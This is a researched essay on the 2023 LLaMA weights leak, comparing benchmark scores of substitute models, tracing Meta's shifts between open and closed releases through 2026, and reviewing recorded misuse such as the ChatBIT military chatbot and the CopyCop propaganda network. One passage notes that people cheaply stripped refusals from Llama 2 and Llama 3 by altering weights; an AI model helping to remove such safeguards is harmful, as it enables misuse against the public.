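Together, a company that rents out computing for AI, began the first replacement project. On 17 April it released RedPajama, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens that it and several universities had assembled by following the LLaMA paper's description of its training data. It then trained the RedPajama-INCITE models on a version of this data. Two Berkeley researchers used the same dataset to train OpenLLaMA. One of them, Xinyang Geng, had worked on the chatbot Koala.

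MosaicML, which sold model training as a service and now belongs to Databricks, released MPT-7B. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B. Llama 2 followed in July and Mistral 7B in September.

Most of the scores below come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which gives MPT and Falcon the higher of their published score and their result in Meta's own test program. The Mistral scores are from *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the RedPajama scores from *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024), and the OpenLLaMA scores from OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA*. The last two groups also retested LLaMA-7B, so the table repeats that model with the results from their test programs.

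| Model | Released in 2023 | Licence | Tested by | WinoGrande | PIQA | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | leaked 3 March | noncommercial research | Meta | 70.1 | 79.8 | 47.6 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | leaked 3 March | noncommercial research | Meta | 73.0 | 80.1 | 52.7 | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | leaked 3 March | noncommercial research | Meta | 76.0 | 82.3 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
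| LLaMA-65B | leaked 3 March | noncommercial research | Meta | 77.0 | 82.8 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| MPT-7B | 5 May | Apache 2.0 | Meta | 68.3 | 80.6 | 42.6 | 26.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 25 May | royalties on commercial use, then Apache 2.0 | Meta | 76.9 | 82.4 | 54.5 | 55.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18 July | Meta's own, commercial use allowed | Meta | 69.2 | 78.8 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18 July | Meta's own, commercial use allowed | Meta | 72.8 | 80.5 | 49.4 | 54.8 |
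| Llama 2 70B | 18 July | Meta's own, commercial use allowed | Meta | 80.2 | 82.8 | 57.4 | 68.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 September | Apache 2.0 | Mistral | 75.3 | 83.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 6 June | Apache 2.0 | Together | 64.2 | 77.4 | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| LLaMA-7B, retested | | | Together | 70.4 | 78.1 | 41.5 | 34.5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | about 7 June | Apache 2.0 | its developers | 67 | 77 | 38 | |
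| LLaMA-7B, retested | | | its developers | 68 | 78 | 41 | |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work.

### Which models matched LLaMA-7B

MosaicML claimed that MPT-7B matched LLaMA-7B. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that each model had the top score on 6 of 12 tasks in MosaicML's own tests. In Weber and colleagues' results on eight standard tasks, many of them also in MosaicML's set, MPT-7B averaged 71.0 and LLaMA-7B 68.8. However, they recorded only 52.5 for LLaMA-7B on ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, where Meta had measured 72.8. Without that test, both models average 71.1.

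MPT-7B did worse than LLaMA-7B on broader tests. On HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford, it scored 44.4 to LLaMA-7B's 47.2. In Meta's own tests, it was ahead in two of eight groups, code and a set of hard reasoning tasks. It scored 26.8 on the MMLU exam, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. So by 5 May, 63 days after the leak, anyone could lawfully download a model that continued ordinary text about as well as LLaMA-7B but answered fewer exam questions correctly.

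OpenLLaMA-7B's developers published a preview on 3 May, after training it on 200 billion tokens, and the finished version was out by about 7 June, when News Radar's *OpenLLaMA* (2023) listed it. It averaged 55 across 21 measures, against 53 for LLaMA-7B. Two odd scores for LLaMA-7B account for the whole lead, one of them a 36 on a test where it got 73 under a slightly different scoring method. GPT-J, which had been public since 2021, averaged 51 on the same measures, so this average is a poor way to tell the models apart.

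Together reported in *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) that its RedPajama-INCITE-7B base model scored 4 points below LLaMA-7B on HELM. A version fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 2 points above LLaMA-7B, but Together had trained it on a wide range of language tasks, and LLaMA-7B had no such training.

### Falcon-40B and the leaderboard

TII announced Falcon-40B on 25 May in a press release carried by ITWeb Africa (2023). The model's first licence (TII, 2023) required commercial users to pay royalties, but the institute dropped them on 31 May. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* described the model as first in the world on Hugging Face's leaderboard and better than LLaMA. If that were right, LLaMA-65B would have lost its lead after 83 days instead of 137.

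The ranking of Falcon-40B above LLaMA relied on the low MMLU scores that Hugging Face's test program gave LLaMA. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy questioned the ranking, and another researcher, Yao Fu, reran the exam and found LLaMA ahead, as Analytics India Magazine reported. In Meta's later tests, Falcon-40B also trailed both LLaMA-65B and the smaller LLaMA-33B in all eight groups of benchmarks. Meta was testing a competitor, but its practice of using the higher of two scores favoured Falcon.

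Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-13B in all eight groups except code. But it needed three times as much memory, so someone whose laptop could only just hold LLaMA-13B could not switch to it.

### Replacement times

In the table, a lawful model matches a LLaMA model if it did at least as well in most of the tests that compared the two. The middle columns include lawful models of any size, while the last two include only those that needed at most about 10% more memory than the LLaMA model they replaced.

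| Leaked model | First match of any size | Days after 3 March | First match in similar memory | Days after 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Falcon-40B | 83 | Llama 2 7B | 137 |
| LLaMA-13B | Falcon-40B | 83 | Llama 2 13B | 137 |
| LLaMA-33B | Llama 2 70B | 137 | Mistral 7B | 208 |
| LLaMA-65B | Llama 2 70B | 137 | Llama 2 70B | 137 |

If MPT-7B counts as a match, the time to match LLaMA-7B would fall to 63 days. A 13B version of OpenLLaMA, finished in June, might shorten the time to match LLaMA-13B with a model that needs similar memory by a few weeks. Models from Chinese developers, which Meta's comparison left out, might shorten some of the other times by weeks.

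Each Llama 2 model in the last column beat the LLaMA model beside it in all eight groups. LLaMA-33B took longest to replace with a model needing similar memory because Meta held back the 34B version of Llama 2, citing a lack of time to test it for safety. Mistral 7B then replaced LLaMA-33B at about a quarter of the size. It scored higher on MMLU, much higher on programming and mathematics, and about the same or slightly lower on common-sense tests. It answered fewer factual questions correctly, scoring 28.8% on Natural Questions to LLaMA-33B's 32.9%, which fits Jiang and colleagues' view that a small model has limited room to store facts.

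These times are for base models. Lawful chatbots took longer, because developers had spent the spring fine-tuning LLaMA. On 22 June, 111 days after the leak, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) ranked chatbots on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks conversations out of 10. Four private models came first, and the next six all used LLaMA. The best of these six, Vicuna-33B, scored 7.12. Mistral's chatbot scored 6.84 that autumn, while a 13B version of WizardLM built on Llama 2 reached 7.2. GPT-4's marks are too unreliable for differences this small to mean much.

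### The recipe and the weights

Meta published the LLaMA paper on 24 February, a week before the leak. The paper gives the share of each data source, the number of tokens, the network design and the training settings, so another team with enough money could train a similar model. The leak released only the weights, which people can run without training anything.

None of the substitutes needed LLaMA's weights for training. OpenLLaMA is the closest to a pure test of LLaMA's recipe, because its developers copied the LLaMA paper's design and settings exactly and trained on RedPajama's data. They started from random weights and built their own tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

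*LLaMA* mentions five snapshots of the web taken between 2017 and 2020 but does not identify them, and it describes a filter for low-quality pages without giving the cut-off. Weber and colleagues picked the first snapshot of each year from 2019 to 2023 and adjusted the filter until the amount of text matched Meta's. They suspect that such differences partly explain why their 7B model fell short. They also blame the Summit supercomputer in Tennessee, whose older processors lacked the number format that keeps modern training stable, so they had to adjust the weights in steps less than half the size Meta used.

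Money was a bigger obstacle for the larger models. Training MPT-7B took nine and a half days on 440 processors and cost about $200,000. LLaMA-65B, which Meta reported training on 2,048 processors for 21 days, would have cost about $2.6 million at the price MosaicML quoted for the same type of processor. Of the two projects that set out to reproduce LLaMA, RedPajama stopped at 7B and OpenLLaMA at 13B. The models that replaced the larger LLaMA sizes came from Meta and from Mistral, a French company. The paper *Mistral 7B* shares four authors with the LLaMA paper, who knew first-hand how LLaMA was made.

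Several teams used LLaMA's weights for comparison. Together's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) gave three main reasons for choosing LLaMA as its target: its weights were "readily available for comparison", its data mix and design were known, and it performed well. The leak may have made the comparison easier, but Together was working with Stanford researchers of the kind Meta approved, and one approved copy would have been enough to run the benchmarks.

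### Whether demand from the leak sped up the substitutes

The replacement times could be misleading if the leak itself shortened them. The leak may have let thousands of hobbyists try LLaMA, and their enthusiasm may have persuaded companies to pay for lawful versions. Without the leak, the public might have waited much longer. The projects' start dates can partly test this explanation.

| Substitute | Earliest recorded work | What it took from LLaMA |
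|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | software from August 2022, training from December 2022 | nothing essential; its design follows Google's PaLM |
| Llama 2 | training from January 2023 | most of the recipe |
| RedPajama-INCITE | computing grant in autumn 2022, data from late March 2023 | the data recipe |
| MPT-7B | training software from about 2021, the model itself in a few weeks of spring 2023 | part of the RedPajama data |
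| OpenLLaMA | code page created 28 April 2023 | the whole recipe |
| Mistral 7B | company founded in spring 2023 | staff and much of the design |

Falcon and Llama 2 were already in training when LLaMA leaked, so neither was started to meet demand created by the leak. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) gives the Falcon dates. Demand could still have affected the terms of release. TII said it dropped the royalties "in response to global demand for inclusive access to AI", according to Jotup's *UAE’s Falcon 40B, World’s Top-Ranked AI Model from Technology Innovation Institute* (2023). But it did so six days after release, when anyone could already download the weights. The start dates also do not show whether TII or Meta would have published these weights if LLaMA had stayed private.

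The objection is stronger for RedPajama. The project used a copy of Wikipedia from 20 March, the newest at the time, so its data work probably began about two or three weeks after the leak. On the day the dataset came out, Willison (2023) wrote that the number of projects built on LLaMA clearly showed "a strong desire for a fully openly licensed alternative". Some of those projects, including much of the work on llama.cpp, depended on leaked copies.

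Together gave a different reason for launching RedPajama, saying that LLaMA and the chatbots based on it were available only for noncommercial research and that it wanted a version businesses could use. Meta's licence would have created that demand even without the leak, and the leak did not satisfy it, because companies could not lawfully build products on stolen weights. Together named Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala as signs of a growing movement, but these chatbots came from universities that probably got LLaMA from Meta rather than from the leak. The project also had its supercomputer time months before Meta announced LLaMA.

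MosaicML also had a commercial motive. Willison thought it released MPT-7B mainly to advertise its training service, and a $200,000 advertisement did not need a wave of new demand to justify it. MosaicML trained the model partly on RedPajama data, so a delay to RedPajama could have delayed MPT-7B, but other large collections of web text were available, and MosaicML also used two of them.

Without the leak, RedPajama, OpenLLaMA and perhaps MPT-7B might have come a few weeks to two months later. This objection applies most to the 63-day figure. Falcon's 83-day figure probably would have changed little.

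The 137-day figures depend on Meta letting the public download Llama 2, a decision the leak may have influenced. If Meta had restricted Llama 2 as it had LLaMA, and the other releases had kept their dates, Mistral 7B would have been the first model to clearly match the three smaller LLaMA models in similar memory, 208 days after the leak. LLaMA-65B would have kept its lead until TII released Falcon-180B in early September, about 187 days after the leak. Falcon-180B scored 70.6 on MMLU, against 63.4 for LLaMA-65B, but at 4.5 bits per weight it needs about 100 GB of memory, too much for the 64 GB MacBooks that could hold LLaMA-65B.

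## Meta's turn to open release and its reversals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Meta was sending takedown notices to websites that hosted LLaMA, but in July it let anyone download Llama 2 and build products with it. If the leak caused this change, its consequences include much of what people later did with Llama models. Meta has changed course twice since. In April 2026 it withheld the weights of its new main model, Muse Spark, and in October it published a version of that model but withheld a stronger one.

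### The senators' letter

The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak on 6 June 2023. They argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" and must have expected some abuse, yet appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risks. They also noted that LeCun had called open models key to Meta's commercial success, perhaps to suggest that the company did not much mind losing control of LLaMA.

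The senators were right that the leak was foreseeable. Clark had bet money on one before it happened, and Meta had given the files themselves to many people. It is harder to judge from outside whether Meta assessed the risk. The company had warned that LLaMA could produce toxic or false text, but that warning did not cover what might happen if the weights spread.

The letter's examples of harm were weaker. The senators wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA would write it. But ChatGPT would probably have written a similar note for someone who left out the word "pretending". The senators also cited Stanford's withdrawal of its Alpaca demo, but Stanford almost certainly got LLaMA from Meta, so the demo is little evidence about the leak.

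They asked nine questions, several with multiple parts, and wanted answers by 15 June. The main ones were:

- How had Meta assessed the chance and the consequences of a leak, and whom had it consulted?
- How many researchers had it approved, and by what criteria?
- What had it done since to limit the damage, including tracking the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam on its own platforms?
- Had it considered keeping the model on its own machines and letting researchers send requests to it?
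- Did it have a policy on when a model was too capable to make public?

Public answers would have settled some things that are still unknown, such as how many people held the files when they leaked.

The senators accepted that open models both help outsiders find flaws and stop a few companies from dominating the field. Several supporters of open models still criticised the senators' letter in comments to VentureBeat. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, did not consider LLaMA's release an unacceptable risk, because the models were smaller and less capable than the best private ones. He thought it was often better to regulate how people use a technology than whether they can get it. He also argued that LLaMA had made little difference to the spread of language models, since Falcon-40B was by then available and, in his view, better. He overrated Falcon, which came out 12 weeks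 after the leak and did worse than the two larger LLaMA models in Meta's later tests.

Vipul Ved Prakash, the head of Together, said that spammers would not use LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write spam. He had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, so he knew the subject, but his company was also producing open models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, saw the letter as intimidation. He worried that lawmakers would pressure the companies that host open models and so regulate them without passing a law. Others suspected that OpenAI or Microsoft was behind the letter, but offered no evidence.

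Meta does not appear to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told employees that week that Meta remained committed to "an open science-based approach to AI research". LeCun came closest to replying on 19 September, when he testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023). In an answer that did not mention the leak, he said that Meta had not made LLaMA open source, had vetted the people who could download it and had used the release to test what the system could be used for. He added that open language models had been available for three years and that the harm had not materialised.

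LeCun described a more thorough process for Llama 2. He said Meta had removed the most toxic material from the training data, and a group separate from the developers had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model produce dangerous content. He also mentioned tests by hackers at the DEF CON conference, but these took place about three weeks after the public release and so could not have informed it.

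Blumenthal had already discussed Llama 2 at a hearing on 25 July, a week after its release. He said that it came with more documentation of its safety work than LLaMA had, but that business decisions seemed to be driving Meta's agenda, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified that the open models released so far posed relatively limited risks. He was much more worried about releases two or three years later, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Like his Anthropic colleague Clark, he had a commercial interest in the question.

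### Evidence that the leak led to Llama 2

Goldman gives the most detailed account of the Llama 2 decision, based on 2024 interviews with Meta's leaders. LeCun recalled that they were surprised by how many researchers and developers wanted the leaked model. People wrote to him, to Zuckerberg and to Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Some said Meta had to open-source LLaMA because it could "create an entire industry, like a new internet".

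These messages led to weekly calls in which the leaders debated whether to publish the next version. Opponents asked how Meta could ever charge for a product that people were used to getting for free, and what its legal position would be if someone used the model for a hacking spree. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the vice president of AI research, argued that an open model would improve faster and at lower cost. Zuckerberg listened to all sides and, by LeCun's account, ended the debate by saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it."

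Besides revealing demand, the leak weakened the case for restricted release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the attempt to restrict access to LLaMA "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". A company whose restricted model leaks still gets blamed for misuse but misses some of the benefits of openness, because reputable businesses will not build products on leaked files.

Zuckerberg's comments from the time are better evidence than these later recollections. In early June 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that Meta had put off the question of commercial use for the first LLaMA. When Fridman asked whether the next version would be open, Zuckerberg replied that the question was "how to do it", though he had nothing to announce. He also praised what outsiders had built, and said that the more efficient methods in llama.cpp had let Meta run its own models with much less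 computing power. This is the clearest example of the leak helping Meta, since some of the work on llama.cpp depended on leaked copies. Within about a week of the interview, VentureBeat reported that Meta was planning a commercial version.

LeCun's account warrants some caution. Goldman interviewed him and his colleagues more than a year after the decision, when Llama had become a success and they had good reason to present its release as a wise response to developers. LeCun and Pineau had wanted an open release all along, and Goldman does not quote any named opponent of it inside Meta. Meta does not appear to have published records of the calls, so outsiders have only second-hand accounts of the opponents' reasoning.

 

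Some of what LeCun described also did not depend on the leak. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg had ordered weekly executive meetings on AI in late January, before Meta announced LLaMA. Meta also received more than 100,000 requests through its application process, so it would probably have noticed strong demand anyway. Publicity from the leak may have produced many of those requests, however. Court records have not settled the matter. The best-known lawsuit over Llama, *Kadrey v. Meta*, centres on the books Meta used for training.

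### Meta's other reasons for opening its models

Meta had long published its research. When Zuckerberg recruited LeCun in 2013, LeCun asked whether Facebook would open-source its AI work and was told that it already open-sourced its platform software. Days after the leak, Meta said it would not give up its open research, as Fortune (2023) reported. But this habit does not explain why Meta restricted every size of LLaMA in February 2023 and then allowed commercial use of Llama 2 in July.

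Competition explains the commercial licence better. OpenAI and Google sold access to their models, while Meta made its money from advertising and could give a model away without losing sales. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of Databricks, told Goldman that Zuckerberg did not want one or two companies to control all access to AI, and that free models were a way to prevent this. The Llama 2 licence fits this explanation because it let most businesses use the model for free but restricted companies with more than 700 million monthly users, mainly to deter Meta's largest competitors.

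Zuckerberg also had a personal grievance against Apple. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, he recalled that around 2012 about 20% of Facebook's business came from games and apps on its platform. That business had little future once people moved to phones, because Apple did not allow another platform within its own. He said such experiences had made Meta keener to invest in open systems.

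Finally, Meta was behind in AI. ChatGPT had made its work look slow, and outside developers offered a cheap way to catch up. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) found a similar pattern across major language models. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release it openly. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely than other businesses to release models openly, perhaps because they can use outsiders' improvements in many of their own products.

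Habibi's figures suggest that the leak may also have left Meta with less to lose by publishing Llama 2. Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 on the MMLU exam, 13.5 points above Falcon-40B, the strongest lawfully available model in Meta's comparison, but only 5.5 points above LLaMA-65B, which anyone could already get. If Habibi's pattern applies to MMLU scores, a lead 8 points smaller would make open release about 8 or 9 percentage points more likely. This is only a rough illustration, since the pattern is a correlation across many companies.

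The leak probably made Meta more willing to publish Llama 2 and allow commercial use, but it was probably not essential. Meta's researchers had wanted an open release before the leak, its business reasons would have been the same, and Zuckerberg had postponed the question of commercial use rather than ruling it out. Without the leak, Meta might have opened its models some months later, or started with a noncommercial licence.

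### From Llama 3 to the closed Muse Spark

Meta announced that Llama 2 was free for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*), but it did not promise to publish every later model. Zuckerberg had said in June 2023 that Meta would need to reconsider open release if AI reached superintelligence (The Decoder, *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*). That autumn he said only that he hoped Llama 3 could be open too, The Decoder reported.

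Meta released Llama 3 in stages from April 2024. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the model would also power Meta AI, the company's assistant. The largest version, released in July, matched or beat the best private models on several benchmarks. Zuckerberg published an essay alongside it, "Open Source Is the Path Forward", arguing that Meta must not depend on a competitor's closed system and that giving Llama away did not undercut Meta's revenue.

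Meta's public commitment to open release was strongest in 2024. In December, Fortune (2024) quoted Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice president, as saying that AI would progress in the coming decades only "if we go the open route". He called it ridiculous to imagine a world that closed off AI and offered "an API for intelligence", meaning a service that developers can use without having a copy of the model.

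Llama 4, released in April 2025, had a poor reception. Zuckerberg told Stratechery that many people had first tried it through hosting companies whose software had bugs, and that Meta had not designed it for the benchmarks open-source developers use. There was also controversy because a team at Meta had tuned a special version to do well on LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and the public version did not have that tuning.

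In the same interview, Zuckerberg said he had expected other companies to adopt Llama as an industry standard and perhaps share the cost of training, but some had started building their own models instead. He also said the decision to open-source a model was "downstream from the decision to build it". Meta built Llama for its own products, so it could stop publishing the weights without giving up its main reason for training the model.

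That July, Zuckerberg wrote in an essay on "personal superintelligence" that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The company reorganised its AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. When the group released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Meta kept the weights private.

### The return to open weights

Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for home computers. Around that time, Alexandr Wang, who leads the new group, said Meta was preparing to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October.

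Meta gave the open version extra safety training because people could run it without the filters of a hosted service. It also tested the model for the most severe risks and reported that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Some observers suspected that the added training had damaged the model, since it was weaker than Muse Spark 1.3, which was already out. Lambert thinks it is more likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2, in which case the training lowered its score by only about one point on a widely used index of model ability.

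The safety training should make the unmodified model harder to misuse, but it is unlikely to stop someone willing to alter the weights, given how cheaply people removed the refusals from Llama 2 and Llama 3. Meta recommends software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open.

The licence is stricter than Llama 2's in some ways. Lambert lists its main terms:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
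- A company with revenue of more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence to deploy the model in products.
- Users must follow Meta's rules on acceptable use.
- The terms also cover altered versions of the model and the text it produces.

The revenue limit, equal to $240 million a year, affects many more companies than Llama 2's limit of 700 million users, which mostly kept out Meta's largest rivals. The new limit gives Meta a chance to charge ordinary businesses. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

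A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta had announced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and kept their weights private. Lambert places them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. Muse Spark Open was the best American open-weight model by some margin, but it trailed Chinese open-weight models that were already available, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

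### How long the leak's influence lasted

| Model | Released | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | approved researchers |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | anyone, except for the 34B version |
| Llama 3 | April to July 2024 | anyone |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | anyone |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | nobody outside Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | anyone |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | nobody outside Meta |
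| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | anyone |

The leak did not permanently commit Meta to openness, since the company kept Muse Spark and Muse Wonder private. Its competitive position better explains the recent decisions. In October 2026 it published a model that was weaker than the best Chinese open-weight models and withheld one that could compete with the leading private models, which largely fits Habibi's pattern. Llama 3 fits less well, because Meta published it even though it was close to the best private models. By then Zuckerberg had staked his reputation on openness, and he still hoped to make Llama the industry standard.

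The leak may have had a more lasting effect on the approach Meta chose in February 2023, which was to send the weights to thousands of vetted researchers. Since then, Meta has either let the public download its main language models or kept the weights to itself. The leak gave it a strong reason not to return to the earlier approach. Meta also had a commercial reason, since a model reserved for noncommercial research earns no revenue and businesses can't build on it.

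## Recorded misuse, 2023 to 2026

The best-documented misuse of a Llama model is by CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network that very likely used altered versions of Llama 3, which Meta had released deliberately. The known cases involving the first LLaMA are smaller. In one, members of a chat server prompted it for racist text and Tinder messages. In another, Chinese military researchers used it to build an experimental chatbot. Some criminal services may also have used a LLaMA derivative. In most of these cases, investigators showed that someone had misused a model, but not that the misuse had harmed anyone.

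### BasedGPT and the Tinder messages

In March 2023 Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, let people on Discord talk to BasedGPT, a chatbot he had built with LLaMA. According to Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot*, the server had more than 350 members. One member asked the bot to rank ethnicities from worst to best, and it produced a long list. Another got it to justify a racial slur.

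The bot was also barely usable. When Vice asked it who won the Second World War, its answer began with the number 40,579,371. Ortega said that nobody could hold a conversation with it and that users had to word their prompts carefully, which is normal for a base model. The members wanted a model without rules. The article doesn't describe anyone using the bot's output against people outside the server.

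The Tinder messages came from the same server. In its June 2023 letter to Zuckerberg, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law wrote that people had already used LLaMA to "automate conversations on Tinder". The letter's source was Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, but that article describes members pasting a match's messages into the bot and copying its reply back into Tinder by hand. Ortega said it was "just a matter of time" before someone automated this.

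Vice could not determine whether anyone had got a date this way. The bot suggested openers about a dog and a new bar but had trouble flirting, and GPT-4 wrote better Tinder profiles in the reporter's tests. The article also mentions CupidBot, an app that sent messages to women on men's behalf, but does not identify the model it used. The senators may have confused the app with the bot.

Such messages may deceive recipients about who is writing them, so the project carried some risk of harm. But it was small, and a member who wanted better lines could have got them from ChatGPT. It may not have depended on the leak, since Ortega said he had got his own copy of the weights legitimately. The leak mattered more for anyone who wanted to run his code, which he published on GitHub without the weights.

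### Which model was behind ChatBIT

*Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT. The article identified the chatbot's base model as "Llama 2 13B" and said that Meta had released that model in February 2023. These details conflict, because Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023.

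ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first LLaMA, the model that leaked, and not on Llama 2. The ChatBIT researchers' own abstract, in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), gives the base model as LLaMA-13B, without a "2". *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, also confuses the two models. It says that ChatBIT's base was derived from Llama 2, but describes a model trained on one trillion tokens and introduced in a February 2023 paper, and both details match the first LLaMA. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) also gives the base model as "Llama 13B".

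It is less certain that the researchers used a leaked copy, because the abstract does not give the source of the weights. Three of them worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University and two at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). One of the university researchers could have applied to Meta for the weights, but an unofficial copy seems more likely. Such copies had been easy to find for more than a year when the researchers published in mid-2024, and Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised.

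Zhang and colleagues wanted a model to answer questions using open-source intelligence, which is information gathered from public sources. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on them to make ChatBIT, which they compared with Vicuna-13B, the university chatbot from March 2023. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on BLEU and three versions of ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model fine-tuned on military text tends to use the same terms as a military reference answer, so it could gain a few points without being more accurate.

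Cheung gives two examples from the paper that suggest some improvement, although researchers choose which examples to print. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described the laboratory's work in detail, while Vicuna got the answer wrong.

Press coverage overstated the result. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The figure probably comes from the Vicuna team's informal claim to have reached 90% of the quality of ChatGPT, a weaker model than GPT-4. Beating Vicuna in 2024 did not put ChatBIT close to the best models of the time.

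Meta's Joelle Pineau was sceptical for a different reason, telling Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models. But those trillions are for training a base model, which the Chinese researchers already had. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned the same model on even fewer examples. A better reason for doubt is Gudibande and colleagues' finding that broad fine-tuning adds little knowledge.

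The researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. The evidence shows that researchers used the model for military purposes, but not that it made the Chinese military more effective.

Other Chinese projects did use Llama 2. According to Cheung, researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC combined it with a second AI system to jam enemy radar in a simulation, and the jamming strategy's score rose by about 25% to 31%. A team at an institute under Norinco, a state arms maker, studied how Llama 2 could control simulated troops in training exercises. Police in Zhejiang province were considering using Llama to summarise reports and decide which incidents to attend first.

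Cheung concludes that this work is improving China's defences, but the examples are research papers, simulations and plans. Haver is more cautious and warns that the people who build or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work.

The Chinese military also had alternatives to Meta's models. Haver judges that the military and its suppliers very likely used models from OpenAI and BigScience, as well as Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The military very likely adopted DeepSeek's models quickly in early 2025. If LLaMA had never leaked, the ChatBIT team could have fine-tuned Llama 2 or a Chinese model instead, probably with similar results.

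### CopyCop before and after it ran its own models

The security company Recorded Future uses the name CopyCop for a network of fake news sites that support Russia's position on Ukraine. Several groups of investigators link the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who fled to Moscow. Dougan has denied owning some of the sites, including DC Weekly, and has denied any connection with the Russian government.

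The network's operators put most effort into a small number of invented stories, often with a fake whistleblower on video. They also use language models to rewrite many real news articles with a political slant, which makes the sites look like working newspapers.

The network first used a commercial AI model and later ran one on its own server, so it offers a rare chance to see what running a model privately added. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles from the network's site DC Weekly, dated April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mainly from the Russian state outlet RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. It then began rewriting them with a model from OpenAI. The researchers identified the company from a note in one article saying that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated the article.

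Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had dropped just before the change and comparing with that quiet period would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out other changes at the site at the same time. In an experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

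By March 2024 the network had published more than 19,000 articles on other sites, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The company identified twelve sites and found many signs that they were using OpenAI's models. Operators had often pasted in the model's instructions by mistake. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same request to take a conservative line against French President Emmanuel Macron's policies.

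That spring the sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems. The Washington Post (2024), citing documents obtained by a European intelligence service, reported that Dougan then lobbied for a server that could generate text without Western technology. An officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, provided money, and the server started up that summer. In December, the US Treasury said in *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* that the GRU had paid for the server, part of the rent on the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites.

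| | With commercial AI | With its own server |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2023 to spring 2024 | from summer 2024 |
| Websites | twelve identified by spring 2024 | at least 100 in 2024, more than 300 new ones in 2025 |
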